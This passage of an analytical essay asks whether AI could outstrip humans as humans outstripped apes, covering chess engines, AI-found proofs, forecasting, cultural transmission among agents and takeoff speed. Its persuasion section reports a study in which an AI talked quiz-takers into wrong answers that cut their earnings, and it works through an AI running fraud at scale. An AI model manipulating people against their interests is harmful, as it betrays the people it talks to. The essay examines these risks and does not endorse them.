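Three other trends did not disappear. Over 10,000 years, scores rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence test performance, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. The schooling trend also appeared when the researchers used variants identified in East Asian studies, but it had weaker support when they used studies that compare family members. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, who probably include many of the same people. A score based on DNA regions linked to language stayed flat.

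These results are a reason to say that brains stayed nearly the same rather than exactly the same. But a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a much smaller rise in intelligence, because the score captures only a small part of what makes people differ. If it explained 10% of the variance in test results, the predicted gain would be about 0.23 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger, since the score misses many relevant variants. Average test results in many countries rose by about three points per decade during much of the 20th century, far too quickly for genes to be the cause.

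Selection could also have had nothing to do with thinking. The variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people store fat. Akbari and colleagues caution that nobody could have measured schooling or test performance in societies without writing, and that they can't tell which trait selection favoured. They found no trend in the score for brain volume. Their data come from one region, so they can't show whether the same happened elsewhere.

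The timing is the strongest reason to doubt that selection explains much of the growth in power. Most of the rise in the three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, but most of the increase in population and energy use came later. In Iceland, selection has even lowered the score for schooling over the past century. Better brains might have helped early farming societies a little, but they can't explain industrialization.

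### Why the inventors still needed human brains

The forager comparison supports the claim that power can grow by several orders of magnitude while individual minds hardly change. This doesn't show that minds are unimportant, because everyone who contributed to that growth already had a human brain. Even the students in the wheel experiment tended to try sensible designs. Derex and Boyd found that people's reasoning abilities were important in producing innovations, even though the groups they studied outdid any individual.

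Under Henrich's formula, numbers can't easily make up for poor learning. If members of a species copied each other so badly that α was 15 times β for a useful skill, they would need about 1.8 million learners, all able to pick out and watch the same expert. If they learned well enough to lower the ratio to 7, they would need only 615. Nobody has measured α or β for chimpanzees, but there are far fewer than 1.8 million of them, and they live in communities of a few dozen to a couple of hundred. On this account, the human brain made accumulation possible in populations that foragers could sustain, and most of the later growth in power came from connecting more such brains and preserving what they learned.

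## How much room is there above the best human performance?

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which runs from the mouse to far beyond Einstein, makes that distance look enormous, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement. We now have measurements for a few tasks. Computers have played chess far better than the best humans for years, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

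### What the ladder compares

Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs when he put Einstein next to the village idiot on the ladder of intelligence. Hofstadter, who wanted them far apart, was probably thinking about achievement. The two views are compatible, because a small difference in design can make a large difference in what someone achieves. But that also means we can't use the ladder to judge how close anyone's performance is to the limit.

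Bostrom used the same ladder in *Superintelligence*. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) reports that Bostrom expects a smaller gap between the village idiot and Einstein than between Einstein and a superintelligence. One of Bostrom's reasons is that engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory and processing power, which is hard or impossible with a brain. He also thinks that humans are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. That is plausible, since the first species able to build a civilisation would start building one before it evolved to be any cleverer.

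The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspects that AI could reach a limit because many problems get exponentially harder as they get larger. If human intelligence is near that limit, future computers might be about as smart as people but with quicker access to more knowledge. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a computer that examined every possibility would need 1.5 million times as much computing power to look four moves further ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Chess engines avoid most of that computation by ignoring unpromising moves. Exponential difficulty can therefore slow progress a great deal, but it is no reason to think the limit is at the human level.

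### Can one scale hold every mind?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale is part of a larger argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress, answers them with a parody by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which came out on April Fools' Day 2017. The paper gives seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, volume, weight or some complicated combination. Another is that humans are universally large, since anyone can stand on a chair.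 A third is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. The AI Futures Project concludes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such puzzles matter only in a few edge cases, and that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Likewise, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

The parody is a good answer when one side is ahead on nearly every measure. A mind that scores higher than another on every test ranks higher however we weight the tests, but if each does better on some tests, the ranking depends on the weights. A superintelligence would by definition be far ahead of the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, so the idea is coherent even without a single scale of intelligence. But an AI can be far ahead of humans on one task and behind them on another, so we have to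 measure the room above the best human performance task by task.

Mocking the comparison with a human-machine team doesn't refute it either. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

### Chess from beginner to engine

Vinding tests the ladder on chess, where players have ratings on the Elo scale. A player whose rating is d points below the opponent's can expect an average score per game of

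1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player 400 points behind scores about 9%, and one 700 points behind about 1.7%. The second player might draw three or four games in a hundred and win none.

The table applies the formula to Vinding's human ratings, to the rating of world number one Magnus Carlsen in *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026), and to the November 2026 rating of Stockfish, the strongest engine, on one widely used list.

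| Player | Elo rating | Expected score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Early beginner | 300 | under 0.001% |
| Novice | 800 | under 0.001% |
| Expert | 2100 | 0.01% |
| Carlsen in May 2026 | 2840 | 0.9% |
| Carlsen at his peak, the best human rating ever | 2882 | 1.2% |
| Stockfish | 3650 | 50% |

On Yudkowsky's ladder, the human range is tiny compared with the space above it. In chess, though, the best human is nearly 2,600 rating points above an early beginner and fewer than 800 below the engine. In 2020, Vinding cited estimates that even a perfect player would be rated only about 3600.

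Engines have since passed that figure and are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18. But engine ratings are not strictly comparable with human ratings, because engines now get theirs by playing each other. Pohl (2026), who runs tests of this kind, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 and warns that realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist. Ratings also vary between lists. Pohl rates Stockfish 18 at 3875, while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 3829 and 4093 in two variants of chess that shuffle the starting pieces. If 3905 is right, Carlsen's expected score falls to 0.2%, but the human range is still about two and a half times as wide as the gap between him and the engine.

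The comparison with Yudkowsky's ladder is not quite fair, however. A beginner and a world champion differ in years of practice as well as talent, and practice doesn't change the design of a brain. Elo points also measure the odds of winning, and nobody knows whether going from 300 to 400 takes as much additional skill as going from 3500 to 3600. So although the chess ratings are strong evidence that human performance varies widely, they are only a weak guide to how much human brains differ.

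Human performance varies widely in other fields too. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. This slow progress counts against the argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range because human brains are so alike. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) calls that argument superficially plausible. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.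 He has not withdrawn his claim about the room above Einstein, and a slow climb through the human range is no evidence against it.

The differences between people are also a poor guide to how hard it would be to build a better mind. AI Impacts points out that harmful mutations keep arising, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard the brain was to improve. Similarly, someone who can make a machine worse by breaking a random part can't necessarily make it better by adding one.

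### Losing with an extra knight

Even if chess leaves only modest room for improvement over the best humans, it is enough for an engine to beat them after giving up a piece. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes online games between Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, and a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero that its developers had tuned to start without a knight. Nakamura lost 14–2. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that he won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% over 80 games without a win.

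Nakamura then played with a whole rook more than the engine. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins and five draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes similar difficulty for other people who started a rook ahead. Nobody won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious error by the human made the game close, and then usually won as the human made further small errors. Slightly better moves add up over a game and can largely determine the result.

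The engine's skill can't make up for every handicap. Nakamura drew a match in which Leela started without its queen, though those games were even faster than his knight and rook games, which gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. Part of the engine's advantage in the knight and rook games came from speed, because people would make fewer mistakes with more time. By 2026 the developers were offering public challenges with other large handicaps, including two missing knights, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

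### Theorems that people couldn't prove

Chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas mathematicians often have to invent new concepts before they can solve a problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

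In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast way to do it.

People still contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof isn't evidence of what Claude could have done alone. Both AIs had also learned from mathematics that people had written, but human mathematicians had the same literature and had failed to prove either conjecture.

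AI can do mathematics faster than people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes agents that took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents mainly put known arguments into a form a computer could check.

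The proofs of the two conjectures probably required greater depth as well. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, and Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she said the proof invents a completely new construction. That is hard to explain as familiar work done faster. Speed and depth are difficult to separate, though, because an AI that can try thousands of ideas while a person tries one will also find more good ones. People may also be able to understand a proof that they couldn't find. A version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines appeared within a week, and it should be much easier to study.

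Mathematicians now know roughly how much room for improvement there was in one problem, computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, which dates from 1965, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that, in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, the best possible method takes about n√(log n) steps. The old method therefore takes about √(log n) times as many steps as necessary. Using base-2 logarithms, that is about 4.5 times as many for a million measurements and 5.5 times as many for a billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which could cancel the gain in practice. The improvement is modest, even though people had used the old method for sixty years without finding it.

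Experts can also be wrong about where the limit is. According to Aaronson, OpenAI in October published an AI-generated method for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note on the algorithm that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible.

### Predicting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. In their view, the main human weakness in chess is speed, which hardly matters for most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts. They also think chance affects many tasks so much that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance. As a test, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical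 events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. The mathematical results don't contradict this, since luck plays no part in whether a proof is valid.

Forecasters often measure their error with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says p, the average score is

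q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is error that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the room for improvement. For an event with a 70% chance, the unavoidable error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

However, the unavoidable part depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a group of events all look 70% likely to ordinary experts, but someone with better information can tell that some have a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. For that person, the unavoidable part falls from 0.21 to 0.09. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if AI can't get much more out of the available evidence than a team of good forecasters can.

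The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think humans have already reached the limit. It argues that people in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and software improved on individual superforecasters. This is a good reason not to assume that today's best forecasting is the limit, though each improvement could also have used up some of the little room that remained. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting.

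In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters. Superforecasters did better than the best AI, with an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. If the trend continued, AI would match them around November 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not gain a meaningful lead was therefore still holding in 2025, and a tie would not refute it, but AI has improved a great deal since then. ForecastBench is also an imperfect test of their prediction, because many of its questions are about things like share prices and economic statistics.

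As in chess, a small lead could matter a great deal if a forecaster can use it many times. An AI with a 51% chance of winning each bet at even odds has about a 98% chance of having made money after 10,000 independent bets. Elections and wars are much rarer than trades on a stock exchange, so a small lead in forecasting them would be worth less.

### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that in most tests of AI persuasion, participants have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In another, the AI had to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without encouragement.

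*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper test. Participants took a quiz and earned more for correct answers, while either a person or the AI Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could also earn a bonus if they succeeded. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for correct answers and when it argued for wrong ones, which reduced the participants' earnings. This is evidence against the prediction, and it comes from a model much weaker than those of late 2026. But the human persuaders were not professionals, and the sums were small, so the result may not extend to larger decisions, such as whether to hand over one's savings.

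An AI could also have a greater effect than the most persuasive human by holding many more conversations at once, even if it were no more persuasive in any one of them. If one person in a thousand falls for a fraud, a fraudster who approaches 20 people a day succeeds about once every 50 days. An equally persuasive AI that contacted a million people would succeed about a thousand times.

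## Could a step like the one from ape to human happen again?

AI already outperforms the best humans at some tasks, but that doesn't show it could leave us as far behind as we left the chimpanzees. Some critics of the chimpanzee comparison argue that a step like the one from ape to human can't happen again because that step was the first of its kind.

### From zero to one

Vinding describes two such steps. One is symbolic language, which let people build concepts and theories. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people can predict the motions of the planets so accurately that a better mind could only refine the predictions. Nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time, either. The other step is cumulative technology. Humans went from using no energy except what they digested to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A successor might use more, but Vinding considers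 that a difference of quantity, unlike the human step from using no outside energy to using some.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a similar argument against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind that apply to minds more capable than their own. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) grants that people are slow and have unreliable memories, but thinks that enough of them with enough time could understand almost anything important. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, gives the example of an imaginary computer that surrounds a star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime and how long its messages would take to reach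 another star.

These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be a complete mystery to us. But knowing in general how a mind works doesn't help us much to compete with it. Anyone can read Stockfish's source code, but a grandmaster who understands its method still loses to it. Similarly, Naam can calculate the star computer's capacity without knowing what it would do.

The step from ape to human may also not be finished. Vinding says that it unfolded gradually, through culture, and has sped up in recent centuries. If the step includes modern science, nobody today can tell how much of it is still to come. If it was instead complete by 1600, when people had writing, geometry and ocean-going ships, then vaccines, electricity and nuclear weapons are only differences of degree, and such differences can clearly transform what a society can do.

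Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), describes eight "major transitions" that John Maynard Smith identified in the history of life, including the move from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and, last of all, human language. Each changed how living things store information and pass it on. Miles thinks evolution can't produce anything cleverer than humans, because natural selection stopped favouring intelligence once culture held large groups together. The ancient DNA evidence for selection during the past 10,000 years casts some doubt on that, and engineers don't depend on natural selection anyway.

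Maynard Smith's list, however, shows that a step can be unique without being the last. Every transition on it was a first, and none of the first seven prevented another. Minds that could copy what they had learned directly into other minds would store and pass on information in a new way, as the transitions on the list did. But eight transitions in four billion years are no reason to expect another soon.

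### What universal minds can do in principle

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of mind than ours for AI to become. He argues that the human brain is a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper always have. If the obstacle is anything else, he argues, Rees is saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

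Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit us in practice. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*), he gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Some versions of this problem would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks people could speed up their own minds with whatever technology made another mind faster. He also guesses that someone could install a human intellect in an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons.

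Patel doubts that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. He also notes that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, and asks whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, they could if they had the right culture and enough motivation. His claim is hard to test because he can attribute any failure to learn to upbringing or motivation.

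Even if Deutsch is right, universality is a weak guarantee. A home computer from 1985 is universal in the same sense as a modern data centre. With enough added storage, it could run a current AI model, but it might take thousands of years to produce one long answer.

The same problem arises for people. Suppose an AI produces a proof with 1.2 billion simple steps. Someone who checked one step a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 10,000 years to finish. Ten thousand people could do it in a year, but each would see only a ten-thousandth of the proof. A computer that checks a million steps a second would need 20 minutes, and its owner would then know that the theorem is true without knowing why. If the AI produced one such proof a week, each week would add another 10,000 years of work for a person trying to follow them all.

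People can sometimes catch up by finding a shorter argument, although not every long proof has a short version. At the same rate, one person would need about 140 years to check the first version of the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines, but less than eight months to check the 76,000-line version.

Limits like these apply to AI too. Naam notes in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that exactly simulating anything with more than a few electrons takes so much computation that chemists use approximations instead. A superintelligence would face the same equations, though it might find better approximations.

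A commenter on Deutsch's argument adds that doing a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. A child in kindergarten could learn the individual operations used in semiconductor physics without knowing what they were for. Deutsch does treat explaining as more than computing, but he then needs a separate reason to think that human explanation has no limits. We couldn't name an idea that no human could think of, even if one existed.

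### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out only one of them.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do 27 years of human thinking in a day and could check the proof above in a year. It would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, deliveries and replies from people, so it would gain the most in fields like mathematics and programming.

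A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists today. The forager comparison is the best evidence that this form could matter, since people became vastly more powerful by connecting more brains of much the same kind. Naam says that corporations are already superhuman in this sense. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, yet it hasn't left the rest of humanity behind. That is a good reason not to expect too much from numbers alone. But Intel can't hire a thousand copies of its best engineer, and its staff can share what they know only by talking, writing and demonstrating.

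A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This form most resembles the step from ape to human, since speed alone would probably help a chimpanzee no more than it would help Vinge's dog. Deutsch thinks this form is impossible. The main evidence that it is possible is that the step from ape to human happened once, but nobody knows whether there is another level above ours. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so AI wouldn't have to begin with the form we understand least.

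### Culture with exact copies

If humans became powerful mainly by learning from each other, AI might become powerful by doing the same better. Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) lists replication and cultural learning among the ways that AIs of roughly human ability could become superintelligent.

Developers can copy a trained model exactly, which avoids the loss of skill that holds human learners back in Henrich's model. If a skill's copying loss α is 7 times the variation β, removing that loss would make a group of 800 learners improve about 28 times as fast, and a group of any size could keep the skill.

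That calculation is too favorable to AI, because identical copies tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, which lowers β. Copying a model also doesn't combine what different copies have learned. If one copy has learned chemistry and another has learned law, developers have to train a model on material from both fields to get both skills in one model, or the copies have to explain things to each other.

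A commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. The commenter adds that a single AI could be an expert in every field, so it wouldn't take years for anyone to notice that a result in one field was relevant to another.

A company can store an AI model forever, but the model can become obsolete, and a successor with a different design can't simply load what the old one learned. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, get upgraded, replaced and retired. It argues that a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, should not be the only authoritative copy of its knowledge, and that other models should be able to interpret its records.

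AI can also learn from far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 50 years, would get through about 2.2 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 5,000 such lifetimes of reading.

### Has AI already had this advantage?

People wrote nearly all of that text. Another commenter in the same discussion says that language models benefit from a "culture overhang", the huge store of knowledge already on the internet, and doubts that someone in 1950 with modern code and computers could have got much out of such models. If so, AI got a large one-off gain from learning what people took thousands of years to work out, and further progress would depend on how fast AI and people can discover new things.

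Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price, for instance, summarises what many buyers and sellers know in a form that other people can act on. If they are right, the arrival of AI is more like the invention of printing than the appearance of a cleverer species, though its effects could still be large, as those of printing were.

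Their description fits a model that summarises existing text better than it fits one that tries things and learns from the results. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to summarise. AI can also learn without human examples where a computer can score the results. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It is harder for AI to learn this way in subjects like history or management, where no program can reliably score the answers.

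AI has therefore probably gained most of what it can from reading what people have already written, but it can still benefit from copying and sharing its future discoveries. The size of that benefit depends on whether AIs can build on each other's work, which researchers have begun to test.

### Experiments with generations of AI

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared generations of AI agents with single agents that had the same total experience. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to guess a sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities they couldn't fully see. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, at first all the time and then less and less, until it had to act alone.

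The generations did better on all three tasks. In one version of the digit task, each generation learned from scratch while watching its predecessor. The second generation outperformed an agent that had trained alone for the equivalent of five generations. The lone agents settled too early on what they learned first, and starting from scratch helped each generation avoid this. In another version, the researchers first taught agents to learn from a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it too much and later improved less from one generation to the next. However, the tasks were very simple, and the researchers picked the best agent for each new generation to watch.

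Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested language models on a harder problem, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules that an agent had to work out. In one condition, a single agent played eight "lives" in a world and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough to state all the rules, and agents who received a note from the designer nearly always succeeded.

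All six models did worse when each agent had to pass notes to the next than when a single agent remembered its earlier lives. The chains of agents lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from remembering. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as a single agent on an even earlier life.

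Liu then varied what the agents passed on. These are the average scores of one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in the last four lives on the ten worlds where it had lost the most:

| How knowledge passed between lives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note drew on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note drew on full records of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Each agent received the full records | 4.29 |
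| One agent played every life | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time. But when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time, because the evidence for it was spread across lives the writer hadn't seen. The table overstates the usual loss, since Liu chose the worlds where it was largest. Across all 56 worlds, letting this model write from the full records recovered about 60% of the loss.

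Exact records are therefore an advantage for AI, because people can't give their successors a complete memory of what they have seen and done. The advantage shrinks when agents have to rely on short summaries, as they may on long projects. Liu contrasts his results with a 2021 experiment in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. The contrast doesn't show that people pass on knowledge better than AI, because Liu's agents faced a new layout in each life and many of his worlds took several lives to work out.

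Differences in what the agents inherited may explain why the two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether generations help. Cook's agents could watch a predecessor in action, while most of Liu's got only a short note. When Liu gave full records to new agents running GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model he tested, they did slightly better on the ten worlds where that model had done worst than a single agent that had experienced everything itself. A fresh start may help AI as long as little of the evidence is lost.

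Other experiments come closer to human culture. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language models invented their own languages and taught some of them to new agents. Only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker ones could learn one. As with the bumblebees at the puzzle box, though, this doesn't show that the learners could improve what they were taught.

Improvement isn't automatic even when agents can share everything they make. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies of AI agents that built institutions, reused each other's creations and accumulated more complex ones. They did this when environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could think about and lasting shared objects reinforced each other. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing.

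*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) proposes a way to build shared discoveries into the models themselves. Agents attempt problems near the limit of their ability, other agents check the answers, the best answers go into a shared memory, and the agents then train on that memory. This would let AIs pass on skills as well as notes, but how well it works depends on how reliable the checking is. If all the agents are copies with the same blind spot, they could approve the same wrong answer and then teach it to every later generation. This danger is smaller in mathematics, where a program can check each proof, than in fields where the only judges are other AIs.

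## Does human evolution predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a sudden takeoff often point out that our ancestors' brains grew three- or fourfold in small steps, yet their descendants became vastly more powerful. If modest improvements to a brain had such a large effect, modest improvements to an AI might too, and developers can make those in months rather than millions of years.

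### Smooth causes and sudden effects

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the human case to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and release more neutrons. Adding a little uranium slightly raises the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Suppose a reaction starts with a million neutrons. If each leads to 0.99 new ones, 43 are left after a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, there are 21 billion, even though the individual neutrons are no different.

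A nuclear chain reaction is a threshold effect, like the one in copying skills. Physicists could measure how close a pile of uranium was to the critical point, but nobody knows what to measure in a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this. They think a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough to cross the threshold, or that AI might need an entirely new design and a decade of research.

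They also mention that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is more than six successive triplings, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The models improved a great deal, but no single tripling gave them anything like the advantage that people have over chimpanzees. Evidently, tripling the size of a mind doesn't produce such an advantage unless the mind is already close to a threshold.

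It is also unclear what "sudden" should mean for AI. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated six or seven million years ago, and most of the measured growth in human power came in the last 11,000 years, less than 0.2% of that time. The same fraction of the 70 or so years since AI research began would be about six weeks. But 11,000 years is still a long time, and the comparison gives no basis for choosing whether to measure suddenness in years or as a fraction of the total time.

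Yudkowsky and Soares's wider argument doesn't depend on a jump, but the possibility matters to them because it affects how soon people must act. If everyone waits until AI is slightly better than humans at every mental task, there may be very little time left.

### From brain size to computing power

In 2023, Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated how much more training computation an AI model would need to make a step similar to the one from chimpanzees to humans. Humans have about three times as many synapses, or connections between neurons, as chimpanzees, so the estimate assumes that the model needs three times as many parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Researchers at DeepMind had found that developers get the best results by increasing both in proportion,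 so the larger model should also have three times as much data. Training it therefore takes 3 × 3, or nine times, as much computation, which Davidson rounds to ten.

How long that would take depends on the growth rate of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Davidson expected it to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, once AI could readily do a fifth of the mental work in the economy. The table shows how long two increases would take at those rates.

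| Increase in effective compute | At 5 times a year | At 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 16 months | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |

The first row shows that AI could cross a gap like the one between apes and humans within about a year, without any break in the trend. Davidson thinks the larger model might gain more than humans did, because it would have three times as much data to learn from, while people spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do.

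However, Davidson's own best guess for the distance between AI that could do 20% of mental tasks and AI that could do all of them was the second row, a factor of 10,000. A chimpanzee can't do 20% of the tasks in a modern economy, but a machine can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others. Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence. AI could therefore take over the first fifth of today's mental work long before it could do the rest. The comparison of brains doesn't account for this because it puts all minds on a single scale. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would cover the whole distance in less than a year, and about a 50% chance that it would take less than three.

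He also looked at differences between people. A brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Tripling a brain's size takes between 11 and 12 successive 10% increases, so the same relationship would predict a gain of nearly 60 points. That is about the difference between an average person and one of the highest scorers in a city of tens of thousands. Such a gain would be very useful, but it looks much smaller than the difference between an ape and a person, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds so far outside the normal range.

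### What natural selection was selecting for

In a 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply to the argument for a jump. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces the reply's usual name to Ngo, who discussed it in 2020.

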